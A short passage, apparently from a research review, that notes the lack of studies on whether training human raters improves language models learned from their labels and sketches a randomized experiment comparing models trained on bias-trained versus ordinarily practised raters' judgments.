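No published study appears to have trained people to rate a chatbot's answers, trained a language model on their labels, and then checked whether the model behaved better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest, but they used a simple driving game. They trained raters so that an algorithm would learn a better reward function from the raters' choices.

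To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign raters to a course on bias or to the same amount of ordinary practice, then have both groups judge the same pairs of answers. They would train one model on each group's labels, with the same settings, and compare the two models' answers. They should repeat the comparison at several strengths of optimisation, because an obvious difference under weak optimisation may almost disappear under strong optimisation.
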